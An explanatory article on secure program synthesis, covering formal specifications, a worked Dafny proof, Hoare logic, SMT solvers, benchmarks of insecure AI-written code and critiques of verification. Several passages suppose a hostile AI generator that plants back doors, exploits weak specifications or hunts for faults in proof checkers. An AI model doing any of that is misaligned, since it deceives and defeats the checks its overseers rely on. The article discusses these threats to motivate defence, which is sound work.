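# Secure program synthesis: generating software with machine-checked proofs of correctness

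## What secure program synthesis is

Secure program synthesis is the automatic production of a program together with a formal specification of what it must do and a machine-checked proof that it meets the specification. It combines two older branches of computer science. Program synthesis is the automatic generation of programs from a description of their behaviour, and formal verification is mathematical proof that a program fits such a description. Only a tiny fraction of the world's software is formally verified, which Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, attribute to a proof taking far more human work than the program does. Interest in combining the two branches rose sharply in 2025 and 2026, once large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants) could write ordinary code and had begun to write proofs.

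Advocates of the idea call the software S, the specification φ (the Greek letter phi) and the proof P, and put the goal in one line:

P ⊢ (S ⊨ φ)

The part in brackets means "S satisfies φ". This claim covers every run of the program that φ covers, including runs nobody will ever try. The sign ⊢ means "proves", so the whole line means "P proves that S satisfies φ". Putting the proof to the left of ⊢ is shorthand, since logic textbooks usually put a list of assumptions there.

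S either satisfies φ or doesn't, whether or not anyone knows which. P is evidence that it does, in a form that a machine can check without trusting whoever produced it. φ can be a modest demand or a very strong one. For a shop's website, it might require that nothing a visitor types into a form ever runs as a database command, which would rule out SQL injection attacks. For a digital currency, it might require that nobody can spend the same coin twice. φ has to refer to parts of S, such as its inputs, outputs and stored data, so changing the program's design often forces a change in φ, which then needs a new proof. For this reason, the advocates treat the three parts as one task.

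### Where the phrase comes from

In *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, Dougherty and von Hippel trace the term "program synthesis" to a 1957 paper by the logician Alonzo Church on circuit design. Researchers also applied synthesis to security well before language models could write code. *Program synthesis for interactive-security systems* (2017) dealt with programs for operating systems that let software run some of its modules with limited privileges. A Microsoft Research talk, *Towards Program Synthesis for Security* (2017), came with an admission that synthesis could still produce only a few lines of code at a time.

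The full phrase "secure program synthesis" came into use in its present sense around the end of 2025, among people who work on both formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying software) and AI safety. Quinn Dougherty, a co-author of the vericoding benchmark, writes a newsletter for this group. Its last issue of that year, *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025), uses the phrase "secure (formally verified) program synthesis", in which "secure" means "proved". Early in 2026, Dougherty and Max von Hippel, a computer scientist who had just finished a dissertation on network protocols, described their work as secure program synthesis. In the spring issue, *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2026), Dougherty reported that there were now too many blog posts on the subject for him to cover. He now distinguishes secure program synthesis in general from its use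 in protecting AI systems, and in *Apr May 2026 AI Security via Formal Methods* (2026) he invited someone else to start a newsletter on the general subject.

The topics that event organisers include are a fair guide to the field's scope. Apart Research's *The Secure Program Synthesis Hackathon* (2026) had four tracks: drawing specifications out of documents and old code, checking that a specification captures the intended behaviour, generating code from specifications, and attacking the proof tools themselves. Only the third is about producing programs. The call for a related fellowship, *Applications Open for the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship*, explains that as code gets easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification and validation.

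Several other terms have nearly the same meaning. In *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, von Hippel uses "scalable formal oversight", a term he credits to Mike Dodds and Evan Miyazono, for any attempt to audit the work of AI systems by formal means. Secure program synthesis is one part of that agenda, although he and Dougherty have also used the two terms interchangeably. Academic papers use "certified program synthesis", as in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026). The idea is older than the label. *Formal AI-assisted code specification and synthesis* (2024) presented a roadmap from the organisations Atlas and Topos for using AI to make formal verification widespread. In *Automatically Engineering Trusted Software* (2025), Brun, Chakraborty and colleagues set out the same three-part programme (specification, code, proof) without using the term "secure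 program synthesis".

### Specifications, proofs and the tools that check them

A formal specification is "simply a formula in a predetermined logic", as Dougherty writes in *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*. Brun and colleagues use sorting to show the step from prose to formula. "The system sorts a list of numbers in non-decreasing order" is an informal specification. The precise version requires that the output be a permutation of the input and that every element after the first be at least as large as the one before it. The permutation requirement is easy to forget, but without it, a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the specification.

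The specification for a piece of code usually consists of preconditions, which the code may assume when it starts, and postconditions, which must hold when it ends. The caller must ensure that the preconditions are true. If one is false, the proof no longer applies and the code may do anything. A program is functionally correct when it computes the results its specification requires on every permitted input. "Correct" therefore always means, as Brun and colleagues put it, "correct with respect to the specification", and a proof has little value if the specification is wrong.

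A proof checker is a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows by the rules of logic. It is deterministic software with no AI in it. Finding a proof may take ingenuity or a lot of computing, but checking one is mechanical. Tools that check proofs fall into two families.

Automated program verifiers, such as Dafny and Verus (for Rust code), hide most of the proof from the programmer. The programmer writes preconditions and postconditions next to the code and adds hints inside it. The tool uses these to generate verification conditions, which are logical formulas that each show, if true, that one step of the program is correct. It then passes them to an SMT solver, a program that tries to decide automatically whether formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data can be satisfied. Code and hints are in the same file, and the programmer often sees only a verdict. This is convenient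 when the solver finishes, but Dougherty complains that when it doesn't, the user learns almost nothing about why.

In proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle, the program is a definition and the specification is a theorem about that definition. The user proves the theorem by writing a script of tactics, which are commands such as "argue by induction" or "apply the associativity law". The tool turns the script into elementary steps, and a small core program, the kernel, checks each one. Writing the script is more work than writing hints for a solver, but a person can read it and follow the argument. Dougherty regards this as a major reason why the companies that combined AI with formal methods in 2025 made almost no use of SMT solvers.

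### An example: the largest element of an array

Take a very small task: given a non-empty array (a numbered row) of integers, return the largest. In a notation close to Dafny's, the specification and a candidate program look like this:

```
method Maximum(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] <= m
  ensures exists i :: 0 <= i < a.Length && a[i] == m
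{
  m := a[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < a.Length
  {
    if a[k] > m { m := a[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

Everything above the opening brace is φ. The `requires` line is the precondition that the array has at least one element. The `ensures` lines are the postconditions that m is at least as large as every element and that m is itself an element. The code between the braces is S. It sets m to the element at position 0, then goes through the array and replaces m whenever an element is larger. P is missing. Dafny would reject the file as it stands because the verifier also needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass through it.

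Together the postconditions leave exactly one possible value for m. If two numbers m and n both satisfy them, then n ≤ m, because n is an element and m is at least as large as every element. By the same reasoning m ≤ n, so the two are equal. The specification becomes nearly useless if either condition is removed. If m did not have to be an element, a program could return the sum of the absolute values of all the elements, which is always large enough. A program could simply return `a[0]` if m did not have to be an upper bound.

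The header still leaves much unspecified. It sets no limit on time or memory, so a program could sort a copy of the whole array first, or waste an hour before returning the right answer, and still pass. It also doesn't cover empty arrays, which the precondition excludes. Some requirements come from the language instead of the header. Dafny requires by default that a method terminate, and it doesn't let a method change an existing array unless the header allows it. Without that second rule, a program could overwrite every element with 0, return 0, and satisfy both postconditions.

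Bursuc and colleagues give a slightly richer example from their benchmark, a function that adds two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The precondition is that both lists contain only zeros and ones. The postconditions are that the result contains only zeros and ones and that its value equals the sum of the two input values. The specification leaves open how the program carries digits and how long the result is. Padding the result with extra zeros at the high end doesn't change its value, so several different outputs are correct. Whether this freedom is harmless depends on the code that uses the result.

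### How it differs from testing, safe languages and ordinary code generation

Testing runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with what the tester expected. An array of ten 32-bit integers can take 2³²⁰ different values, roughly a 2 followed by 96 zeros, so nobody will ever test `Maximum` on all of them. A proof covers them all, along with arrays of every other length. Because testing leaves most inputs unchecked, flaws can go unnoticed for years. Bursuc and colleagues mention Shellshock, a security flaw in the Bash command interpreter that went undiscovered for 25 years. Testing is still useful because it can expose a specification that doesn't match what people wanted. When a benchmark task came with unit tests (small checks on individual functions), Bursuc and colleagues withheld them from the language model and ran them on the finished program as an additional check.

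A memory-safe language such as Rust provides guarantees by proof-like means. Its compiler rejects ordinary code that could use memory after the program has released it, and the programmer does not have to write a specification to get this protection. But the guarantee is the same for every program. A Rust function named `maximum` that returns the smallest element will compile, and so will a web server open to SQL injection. Brun and colleagues class memory safety among the implicit specifications, which are assumptions about well-behaved software that hold for almost any program and do not specify what a particular program should do. A compiler also needs a method that reaches a verdict on every program in reasonable time, and for most interesting properties no method can give the right answer for all programs. Secure program synthesis avoids this problem by looking for a proof about one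 program at a time.

The remaining neighbours differ mainly in what a person supplies and what the machine has to produce.

| Task | Starting point | What the machine produces |
|---|---|---|
| Code generation from a prose prompt ("vibe coding") | Description in ordinary language | Program |
| Verification of existing code | Program and specification | Proof |
| Vericoding | Specification | Program and proof |
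| Secure program synthesis | A person's intentions, in whatever form | Specification, program and proof |

Code generated from a prompt may well be correct, but without a specification φ to check it against, the only evidence comes from tests and reading. Verification of existing code has a φ but has to work with the program as written. A system that also writes the program can change it. Bursuc and colleagues, who introduced the word "vericoding", let the model rewrite its program between attempts if that made the proof easier. Dougherty and von Hippel explain that this helps because a proof assistant may handle a list easily when the code processes it from one end and badly when the code starts from the other, although both versions compute the same thing.

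Vericoding does not require the model to write the specification. Some benchmarks, such as VerifyThisBench, give the model only a description in ordinary language and require it to write the specification, program and proof. This is riskier, because a model that chooses its own specification φ can choose one that is easy to satisfy. A person still has to judge whether φ expresses what they meant. In the scheme of Brun and colleagues, the user reaches that judgement through repeated exchanges with the system.

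### Whether "secure" means more than "correct"

Removing the word "secure" would not change the definition of the task, and von Hippel thinks this is right because security and correctness depend on each other. He argues that attackers usually chain together small unintended behaviours that each seem harmless, rather than finding one catastrophic mistake. No incorrect behaviour is therefore safe to ignore, and software has to be correct to be secure. Conversely, nobody would call a program correct if it had a serious security hole. The abstract of his dissertation, *Verification and Attack Synthesis for Network Protocols* (2025), already lists bugs, crashed components and attacks together as things that can stop a protocol from meeting its requirements.

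Other authors distinguish security from correctness. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) sorted software into four levels of quality, with "secure" and "critical" as separate levels. In *Future Secure Programming*, a set of university lecture slides, Hussain says a vulnerability requires both a flaw and an adversary who can reach it. By that definition, a wrong answer from `Maximum` is a bug but not a vulnerability if no outsider can reach the program. *Interactive synthesis of code-level security rules* (2017) likewise treats "does it behave as expected?" and "does it violate a security policy?" as separate checks.

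Encryption shows why someone might want both checks. A natural specification for an encryption routine is that decrypting an encrypted message gives back the original. A routine that leaves every message unchanged satisfies this specification but provides no secrecy. Von Hippel's side can answer that secrecy was always a requirement, that φ omitted it, and that the routine is incorrect once secrecy is included. That seems right, and it makes part of the dispute about terminology. But secrecy is also a different kind of requirement, because it compares runs of a program, while a postcondition such as those for `Maximum` describes a single run. If two runs differ only in the secret, an observer must not be able to tell them apart. Specifications of this kind need other logical tools, and developers who think only in preconditions and postconditions may never write them down.

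No formula defines security in general; φ records somebody's decision about which behaviours are unwanted. Dougherty concludes that a proof prevents attacks that exploit a gap between the specification and the implementation, but doesn't help against attacks that exploit a gap between the specification and the world, where the program did exactly what φ required and φ was wrong.

The disagreement affects how much φ should contain. If harmless-looking faults combine into attacks, a proof that rules out only double spending leaves many other faults for an attacker to combine, so the specification has to cover as much of the program's behaviour as possible. If a flaw matters only when an adversary can reach and exploit it, a short list of well-chosen properties is worth proving by itself and takes much less work.

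## Why it is proposed for software written by AI

People trust an experienced colleague's code partly because of that colleague's record, but they have less reason to trust code from a language model. The model may have misinterpreted the task or repeated a flaw common in its training data. In the worst case, it may have hidden a back door in the code, because someone tampered with its training or because it has aims that its developers didn't intend. A machine-checked proof shows that the program satisfies its specification, regardless of the author's competence or motives.

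The argument has four steps:

1. A generator produces a program S and a proof P. It may be careless or hostile.
2. A checker accepts the pair only if every step of P follows by the rules of logic and the conclusion is that S satisfies the specification φ.
3. If the checker has no faults, every program it accepts satisfies φ.
4. If φ excludes everything the user wants excluded, an accepted program is fit to run.

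The checker rejects faulty proofs whether the generator is careless or hostile. A false statement has no valid proof, so either kind of generator can waste only the user's time and computing power. Tests give weaker protection. A hostile author could write a version of `Maximum` that fails on a single array of ten numbers. Random tests would almost certainly miss that array, but Dafny would reject the program.

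The user still has to trust the checker. Nobody can read a language model's billions of parameters, but experts can examine the kernel of a proof assistant once and then use it to check every proof. This applies less well to Dafny and Verus, whose results also depend on a large SMT solver. Trusting the checker is riskier when the generator is hostile than when it is merely careless, because a hostile generator can deliberately search for faults in the checker.

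The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. When a hostile generator also writes φ, somebody else has to check it for missing clauses. Checking φ saves work only if φ is easier to get right than S. For `Maximum` the gain is small, since the header is nearly as long as the code. The gain is larger for sorting, where the same two conditions cover both a ten-line program and a heavily optimised one of several hundred lines. The argument also assumes that the user runs the same program that the checker verified.

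### Security flaws in AI-written code

All this would matter less if models already wrote secure code. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested six leading coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. For each of 150 real vulnerabilities, the researchers removed the affected code from the project and asked the agents to write it again. They did this at three scales, from single functions to a large part of the project. The instructions described what the code should do but did not mention security. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

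Between 73.6% and 91.3% of the results worked, depending on the model. The best model, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and withstood the attack in only 25.1% of the 450 tasks. In one task, Kimi K3 rebuilt a service that imports data from uploaded archives. It wrote 33 checks of its own. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because its parser let an uploaded file create objects of any type the file named. Adding one sentence to the instructions to ask for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working, secure results from 24.7% to 46.2%.

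These rates don't describe everyday code, because Wu and colleagues favoured difficult cases and took every task from code that already contained the flaw. The original programmers had therefore failed every task, so the benchmark can't show that models write less secure code than people do.

Models write working but insecure code much less often when the task is a short, self-contained function. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, found that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 13% of attempts, against about 64% in the benchmark of Wu and colleagues. The worst of the newest flagship models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 28%. The study compared 32 models from seven companies over successive releases. Every company's newest flagship wrote secure, working code more often than its oldest, but all of them still wrote some working code that was insecure. Some newer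 models made mistakes that earlier ones had avoided. For one task, earlier flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that used a plain text search, while the newest ones wrote code that interprets the user's input as a search pattern, which lets an attacker exhaust the computer's resources. Better models may make insecure code less common without anyone writing a proof, but users can't assume that an upgrade makes their code safer.

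### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

AI has also made it much easier to find flaws in existing software. In April 2026 Anthropic, an AI company, began giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not yet released to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by 22 May it had reported 23,019 candidate flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude reports, before anyone has checked it.

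Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of these candidates by then, about 8%, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. The later figures in this table come from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) and include findings by other Claude models.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
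| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

More than half of the reports that maintainers had received by November were sent without outside review, so the rows are not successive stages of one queue. Even so, in May Anthropic named the human capacity to check, report and patch flaws as the bottleneck, and some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described the company as still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

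Critics doubt that the candidates are as dangerous as the totals suggest. Help Net Security notes that the first 1,900 were probably not a random sample, so the high share of confirmed flaws may not hold for the rest. Mythos had also rated 13 of 27 catalogued flaws as more severe than maintainers and independent scorers later did. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that Anthropic was asking for trust without releasing details. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts about 1,650 duplicates and only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 629 fixes on the dashboard. It also reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as minor, with nine still to assess. These objections weaken the claim that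 Mythos has found thousands of serious flaws, but not the point about the shortage of people, because false alarms also take up maintainers' time.

Maintainers will also have less time to fix serious flaws. From January 2027, Anthropic will publish such flaws 30 days after reporting them, down from 90, because another model may well find the same flaw in the meantime, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026).

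The formal-methods company Galois argues that defenders will lose this race because they have to find every flaw, while an attacker needs only one. Its *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* proposes proving critical software correct before release. Like the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann, the company expects AI to make such proofs much cheaper.

The backlog only partly supports this conclusion. It concerns existing code, so it is weak evidence about the quality of code that models write. It also builds up mainly where volunteers have to deal with reports from outside. Organisations that search their own code do better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, and business customers used another Claude model to patch over 2,100 in three weeks, as Anthropic reports. A developer could also have an AI reviewer search new code before release, without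 any proofs. But such a search doesn't show that no flaws are left, whereas a proof does so for the kinds of flaw that φ excludes.

### Excluding attacks that nobody has listed

Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT who works on verified software, argues that for a large class of attacks, this doesn't require a φ that lists every kind, known or not yet invented. The class is code injection, in which an attacker's input makes a system run instructions the attacker chose. Examples include SQL injection and the buffer overflow, in which input runs past the end of the memory reserved for it and overwrites what lies next to it.

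Suppose φ forbids at least one behaviour that injected instructions could produce. If some input let an attacker run arbitrary instructions, the attacker could use it to produce that behaviour and violate φ. But the proof shows that no input can make the system violate φ, so no input lets an attacker run arbitrary instructions.

Chlipala's example is an internet service that adds positive numbers. Its specification might define the correct sum for every request, or require only that every output be positive. Both versions exclude code injection without mentioning it, because an attacker who could run arbitrary code could make the service return zero. The person writing the specification describes what the service is for and doesn't have to know the attacker's methods. This would be valuable for AI-written code, since in tests by Wu and colleagues, almost no attempt at a task with a code-injection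 risk avoided the flaw.

The conclusion depends on how a run is defined in the proof. If the service is modeled as a mathematical function on numbers, the model contains no memory that could overflow, so the proof does not rule out an overflow in the compiled program. To exclude the attack, the proof has to model execution in enough detail for the attack to be possible in principle, or a further proof has to connect the mathematical function to the machine code that runs.

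The injected code must also be able to produce BAD. Suppose the adding service runs an attacker's code inside a closed compartment and then replaces any result below 1 with 1. All its outputs are positive, so it meets the weaker specification even though the attacker can run any code in the compartment. The stronger specification would exclude this design, because the attacker could cause a wrong sum.

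A hostile author can exploit a weak φ more directly. If φ only requires a service to return positive numbers, a service that answers every request with 7 satisfies it, and the proof is valid. Chlipala's argument shows that outsiders can't take full control of a verified system. The generator can still build in harmful behaviour that φ allows, so anyone who distrusts the generator needs a much more complete specification than the argument suggests.

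Some harms don't show up in a program's outputs. A password check that stops at the first wrong character takes slightly longer when the first characters are right, and an attacker who measures the delay can work out the password one character at a time. If φ specifies only which passwords the check accepts, code with this flaw can still satisfy it. Chlipala acknowledges that people writing specifications have overlooked timing leaks. Other harms come from violating a policy that nobody wrote down, such as which customer records a web page may display. The agents that Wu and colleagues tested did worst on this kind of flaw. They wrote working code that kept confidential information private in 0.7% of attempts, compared with 34.3% for working code that avoided flaws in memory handling. A proof would help with such policy flaws only after someone had put the policy into φ.

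### A test with hired attackers

In the 2010s, DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, ran the best-known practical test of these ideas, a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). Its teams rebuilt software for a small quadcopter and for Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Before this work, a red team (hackers hired to attack the system) could easily take over the aircraft.

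The main verified component was seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. It keeps the programs on a computer apart, so that one can affect another only through channels the designers have allowed. On the Little Bird, it separated essential software from less important software that had no proof. The red team started with access to the less important software, which is more than an outside attacker could expect, but could not reach the flight controls from there in the six weeks they had.

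This is good evidence that a proof about a real component can withstand skilled attackers, and that a system can be much safer even if most of its code is unverified. But it was a single trial of limited length. The teams had also redesigned the software to keep its parts separate, and nobody tested the same design without the proofs, so the result doesn't show how much the proofs contributed. People did all the work without language models.

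### Objections to proofs about AI systems

The best-known critics of formal verification in AI safety object to a more ambitious use of it than proving programs correct. In Guaranteed Safe AI, a 2024 proposal, David Dalrymple and colleagues call for developers to prove that an AI system itself will behave safely. This requires a world model (a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings), a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification under the world model.

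Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather put the effort into asking directly what could go wrong. He also argues that even a small language model has billions of numerical parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. A proof that treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact would, he says, be irrelevant to the real model. He isn't hostile to formal methods, and he maintains Hypothesis, a popular library that tests programs on random inputs against properties that should always hold.

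Andrew Dickson, another critic, focuses on the physical world. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a verification tool to show that bugs in the lander's onboard software would not make it fail, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions. He is especially sceptical of a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro for DNA synthesis machines with a proof that they can't make anything dangerous. He argues that predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating the human body in detail over years. In 2022, researchers could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

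Defenders reply that Dickson criticizes an exaggerated version of the proposal. Proving that a machine won't make certain known pathogens doesn't require simulating the human body. This is a fair answer for a list of known sequences, but it means giving up the stronger claim that the machine can't make anything harmful.

Secure program synthesis avoids most of these difficulties because its proofs are about the program the AI writes, not about the AI. A sorting routine, for example, has a precise meaning in its programming language, and specifying it doesn't require a theory of human biology. The proof doesn't refer to the AI's parameters either. Both critics accept this narrower aim. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to develop verified software, though not as a substitute for other AI safety work. Dickson thinks verified code would be worthwhile in power plants and water treatment.

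Some of their objections still apply. A proved controller for a water plant can open the wrong valve if a sensor gives a false reading, unless φ requires it to cope with false readings. Dickson also points out that a customer who uses a system over the internet can't tell whether it is the one that the proof describes. The operator of a server can check a proof and run the program that comes with it, but people who only connect to the server have to take the operator's word that it is running that program. A proof also covers only the finished program, so it wouldn't prevent a coding agent with access to a company's network from doing damage while still working on the program.

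## How a program is proved to meet its specification

A proof about a program is made of statements about the program's state, meaning the values of all its variables at a given moment. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation for such statements, which textbooks now write as

{P} C {Q}

This is a Hoare triple. It means that if P is true when the code C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. (P is a precondition here, whereas in P ⊢ (S ⊨ φ) it stood for a proof.) For example, {x = 4} x := x + 1 {x = 5} is a true triple. Code that runs forever satisfies every triple, so termination must be proved separately. Leroy (2021), in *Program logics, first lecture*, traces the idea back to Alan Turing's 1949 paper on checking a large routine and Robert Floyd's 1967 work.

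### Rules for each kind of statement

Hoare gave a rule for each kind of statement in a simple programming language. A few years later, *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (Dijkstra, 1975) turned the rules into a calculation. The weakest precondition wp(C, Q) is the least demanding condition on the starting state that guarantees that C finishes with Q true. C therefore meets its specification if the specification's precondition implies wp(C, Q). In the table, ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "implies".

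| Code | Hoare's rule | Weakest precondition for Q |
|---|---|---|
| x := E | {Q with E in place of x} x := E {Q} | Q with E in place of x |
| C₁; C₂ | {P} C₁ {R} and {R} C₂ {Q} give {P} C₁; C₂ {Q} | wp(C₁, wp(C₂, Q)) |
| if B {C₁} else {C₂} | {P ∧ B} C₁ {Q} and {P ∧ ¬B} C₂ {Q} give {P} if B {C₁} else {C₂} {Q} | (B ⇒ wp(C₁, Q)) ∧ (¬B ⇒ wp(C₂, Q)) |
| while B {C} | {I ∧ B} C {I} gives {I} while B {C} {I ∧ ¬B} | No general formula that a tool can use |

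The assignment rule works backwards. If k ≤ 10 must be true after k := k + 1, then k + 1 ≤ 10 must be true before it. The sequence rule repeats this from the last statement to the first. Another rule lets a proof replace a precondition with a stronger one, or a postcondition with a weaker one.

In the loop rule, I is the loop invariant. If one pass through the loop preserves I, so does any number of passes, so I is still true when the loop stops. At that point B is false, because otherwise the loop would continue. The rule doesn't provide a method for finding I.

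### The array example worked through

The program `Maximum` from the first section needs this invariant between the loop condition and the loop body:

```
  while k < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= k <= a.Length
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> a[i] <= m
    invariant exists i :: 0 <= i < k && a[i] == m
```

The invariant is that k is in range, m is at least as large as every element seen so far (those at positions 0 to k − 1), and m equals one of those elements. For the array 3, 7, 5, the loop starts with k = 1 and m = 3, then reaches k = 2 and m = 7, and ends with k = 3 and m = 7. The invariant is true at each of these points.

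Write Inv(k, m) for the three lines together. The rules then produce three verification conditions:

```
Start:  a.Length > 0  ==>  Inv(1, a[0])

Pass:   Inv(k, m) && k < a.Length  ==>
          (a[k] > m   ==>  Inv(k+1, a[k])) &&
          (a[k] <= m  ==>  Inv(k+1, m))

End:    Inv(k, m) && !(k < a.Length)  ==>  both postconditions
```

The middle condition comes from working backwards through the loop body. The last statement is k := k + 1, so Inv(k + 1, m) must be true just before it runs. The `if` statement before it gives two cases: either m becomes a[k] or m stays the same.

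The invariant holds when the loop starts. The array has at least one element, so 1 ≤ 1 ≤ a.Length. The only position below 1 is 0, and m equals a[0], so m is one of the elements seen so far and is at least as large as all of them.

Each pass through the loop preserves the invariant. Since k < a.Length, k + 1 is still in range. If a[k] > m, then a[k] is also greater than every earlier element, since those are at most m by the old invariant. It is therefore the largest element up to and including position k. If a[k] ≤ m, then m is still the largest, because the earlier elements are at most m and one of them equals m.

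When the loop stops, k ≥ a.Length. The invariant also guarantees k ≤ a.Length, so k = a.Length. Substituting a.Length for k turns the second and third lines of the invariant into the two postconditions. Without the range in the first line, k might have passed the end of the array, and the position where a[i] equals m might not exist.

These conditions show that the result is right if the loop stops. A proof that it stops uses a measure, a whole number that never goes below zero and gets smaller with every pass. Here the measure is a.Length − k. The invariant keeps it from becoming negative and each pass lowers it by 1, so the loop can't continue forever. Dafny infers this measure from the loop condition, but the programmer has to supply one for loops where the measure is less obvious.

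Dafny also generates conditions to check that the program never reads outside the array. The precondition ensures that reading a[0] is safe, and the invariant's first line and the loop condition together ensure that reading a[k] is safe.

*Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2024) includes a version of this program that finds the smallest element instead. Its body is five lines long, and its specification and invariants take another six.

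### How an SMT solver settles a verification condition

Dafny sends these conditions to an SMT solver called Z3, which searches for a counterexample to each one. For the Pass condition, a counterexample would be an array and values of k and m that satisfy the invariant before the pass and violate it afterwards. If Z3 returns "unsatisfiable", no counterexample exists, and the condition is proved.

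In *Sundance*, Shah, Jones and colleagues (2026) follow a very similar condition through a solver they wrote. Their function, written in Rust for the verifier Verus, returns an upper bound for a list of integers. It starts from 0, so it returns 0 for a list of negative numbers, which its specification allows. The query for a single pass takes fewer than 30 lines in simplified form. The full query has about 6,000 lines because Verus adds many general facts about lists and other standard data.

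In the notation of `Maximum`, let m′ be the value of m after the pass, so that m′ is the larger of m and a[k]. The solver assumes that some element seen so far is now greater than m′, and reasons as follows:

1. It gives the element's position a name, j. Then 0 ≤ j < k + 1 and a[j] > m′.
2. It applies the old invariant to j, which gives a[j] ≤ m if j < k.
3. It splits the problem into the cases j < k and j ≥ k.
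4. If j < k, then a[j] ≤ m ≤ m′, which contradicts a[j] > m′.
5. If j ≥ k, then j = k, because j is a whole number below k + 1. So a[j] = a[k] ≤ m′, which is again a contradiction.

The SMT solver contains a SAT solver, which assigns "true" or "false" to basic statements such as j < k. Other modules check whether these assignments are consistent with the rules for numbers and arrays. If they aren't, the modules add a formula that rules out that combination, and the SAT solver tries another. If no combination is left, the query is unsatisfiable.

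Step 2 causes the most trouble. The invariant is about every position, so the solver could apply it to infinitely many values. Verifiers therefore attach patterns to such statements to limit when the solver applies them. With the pattern in this example, the solver applies the invariant to a position j only if a[j] already occurs in the problem. This keeps the search small, but if the useful expression never occurs, the solver never tries the step that would complete the proof. As Misu and colleagues note, Z3 can fail even when a proof exists. The programmer then has to help, for example by adding an assertion that contains the missing expression.

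### Missing invariants and unstable proofs

When verification fails, the code may be wrong, the specification may be wrong, or the verifier may need another annotation. The Dafny project's website has an example of a missing annotation. A method computes the whole-number square root r of N by starting r at 0 and adding 1 as long as (r + 1)² ≤ N. The specification requires that r² ≤ N < (r + 1)². The method is correct, but Dafny can't prove it. Dafny can infer that N < (r + 1)² because the loop condition is false when the loop stops. The other half, r² ≤ N, is true throughout the loop, but Dafny can't infer this because it doesn't simulate the passes one by one. Adding r² ≤ N as a loop invariant lets Dafny complete the proof.

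Some programs don't need this kind of help. When researchers on the same project removed all annotations from 326 Dafny programs, only 83 failed to verify.

*Loop invariants* (Furia, Meyer and Velder, 2012) distinguishes bounding invariants, such as 1 ≤ k ≤ a.Length, from essential invariants, which lead to the postcondition. Tools can often find bounding invariants automatically. A common way to get an essential invariant is to replace a constant in the postcondition with a variable. Replacing a.Length with k in the postconditions of `Maximum` gives the last two lines of its invariant.

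This doesn't work for every loop. Another program by Furia and colleagues finds an array's maximum by repeatedly discarding the smaller of the two end elements. Its specification is the same, but its invariant is that the maximum of the remaining elements equals the maximum of the whole array. The same method was a challenge in a 2011 verification competition, and *A Complete Approach to Loop Verification with Invariants and Summaries* (2020) gives two invariants that work for it. The invariant therefore depends on how the program reaches its answer, which the specification doesn't describe. Language models now write many of these annotations.

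Even a complete set of annotations may stop working after a change that makes no logical difference, such as renaming a variable. The solver uses rules of thumb to choose its next step, and such a change can lead it into a much longer search. The verifier then stops the solver at a time limit and reports failure.

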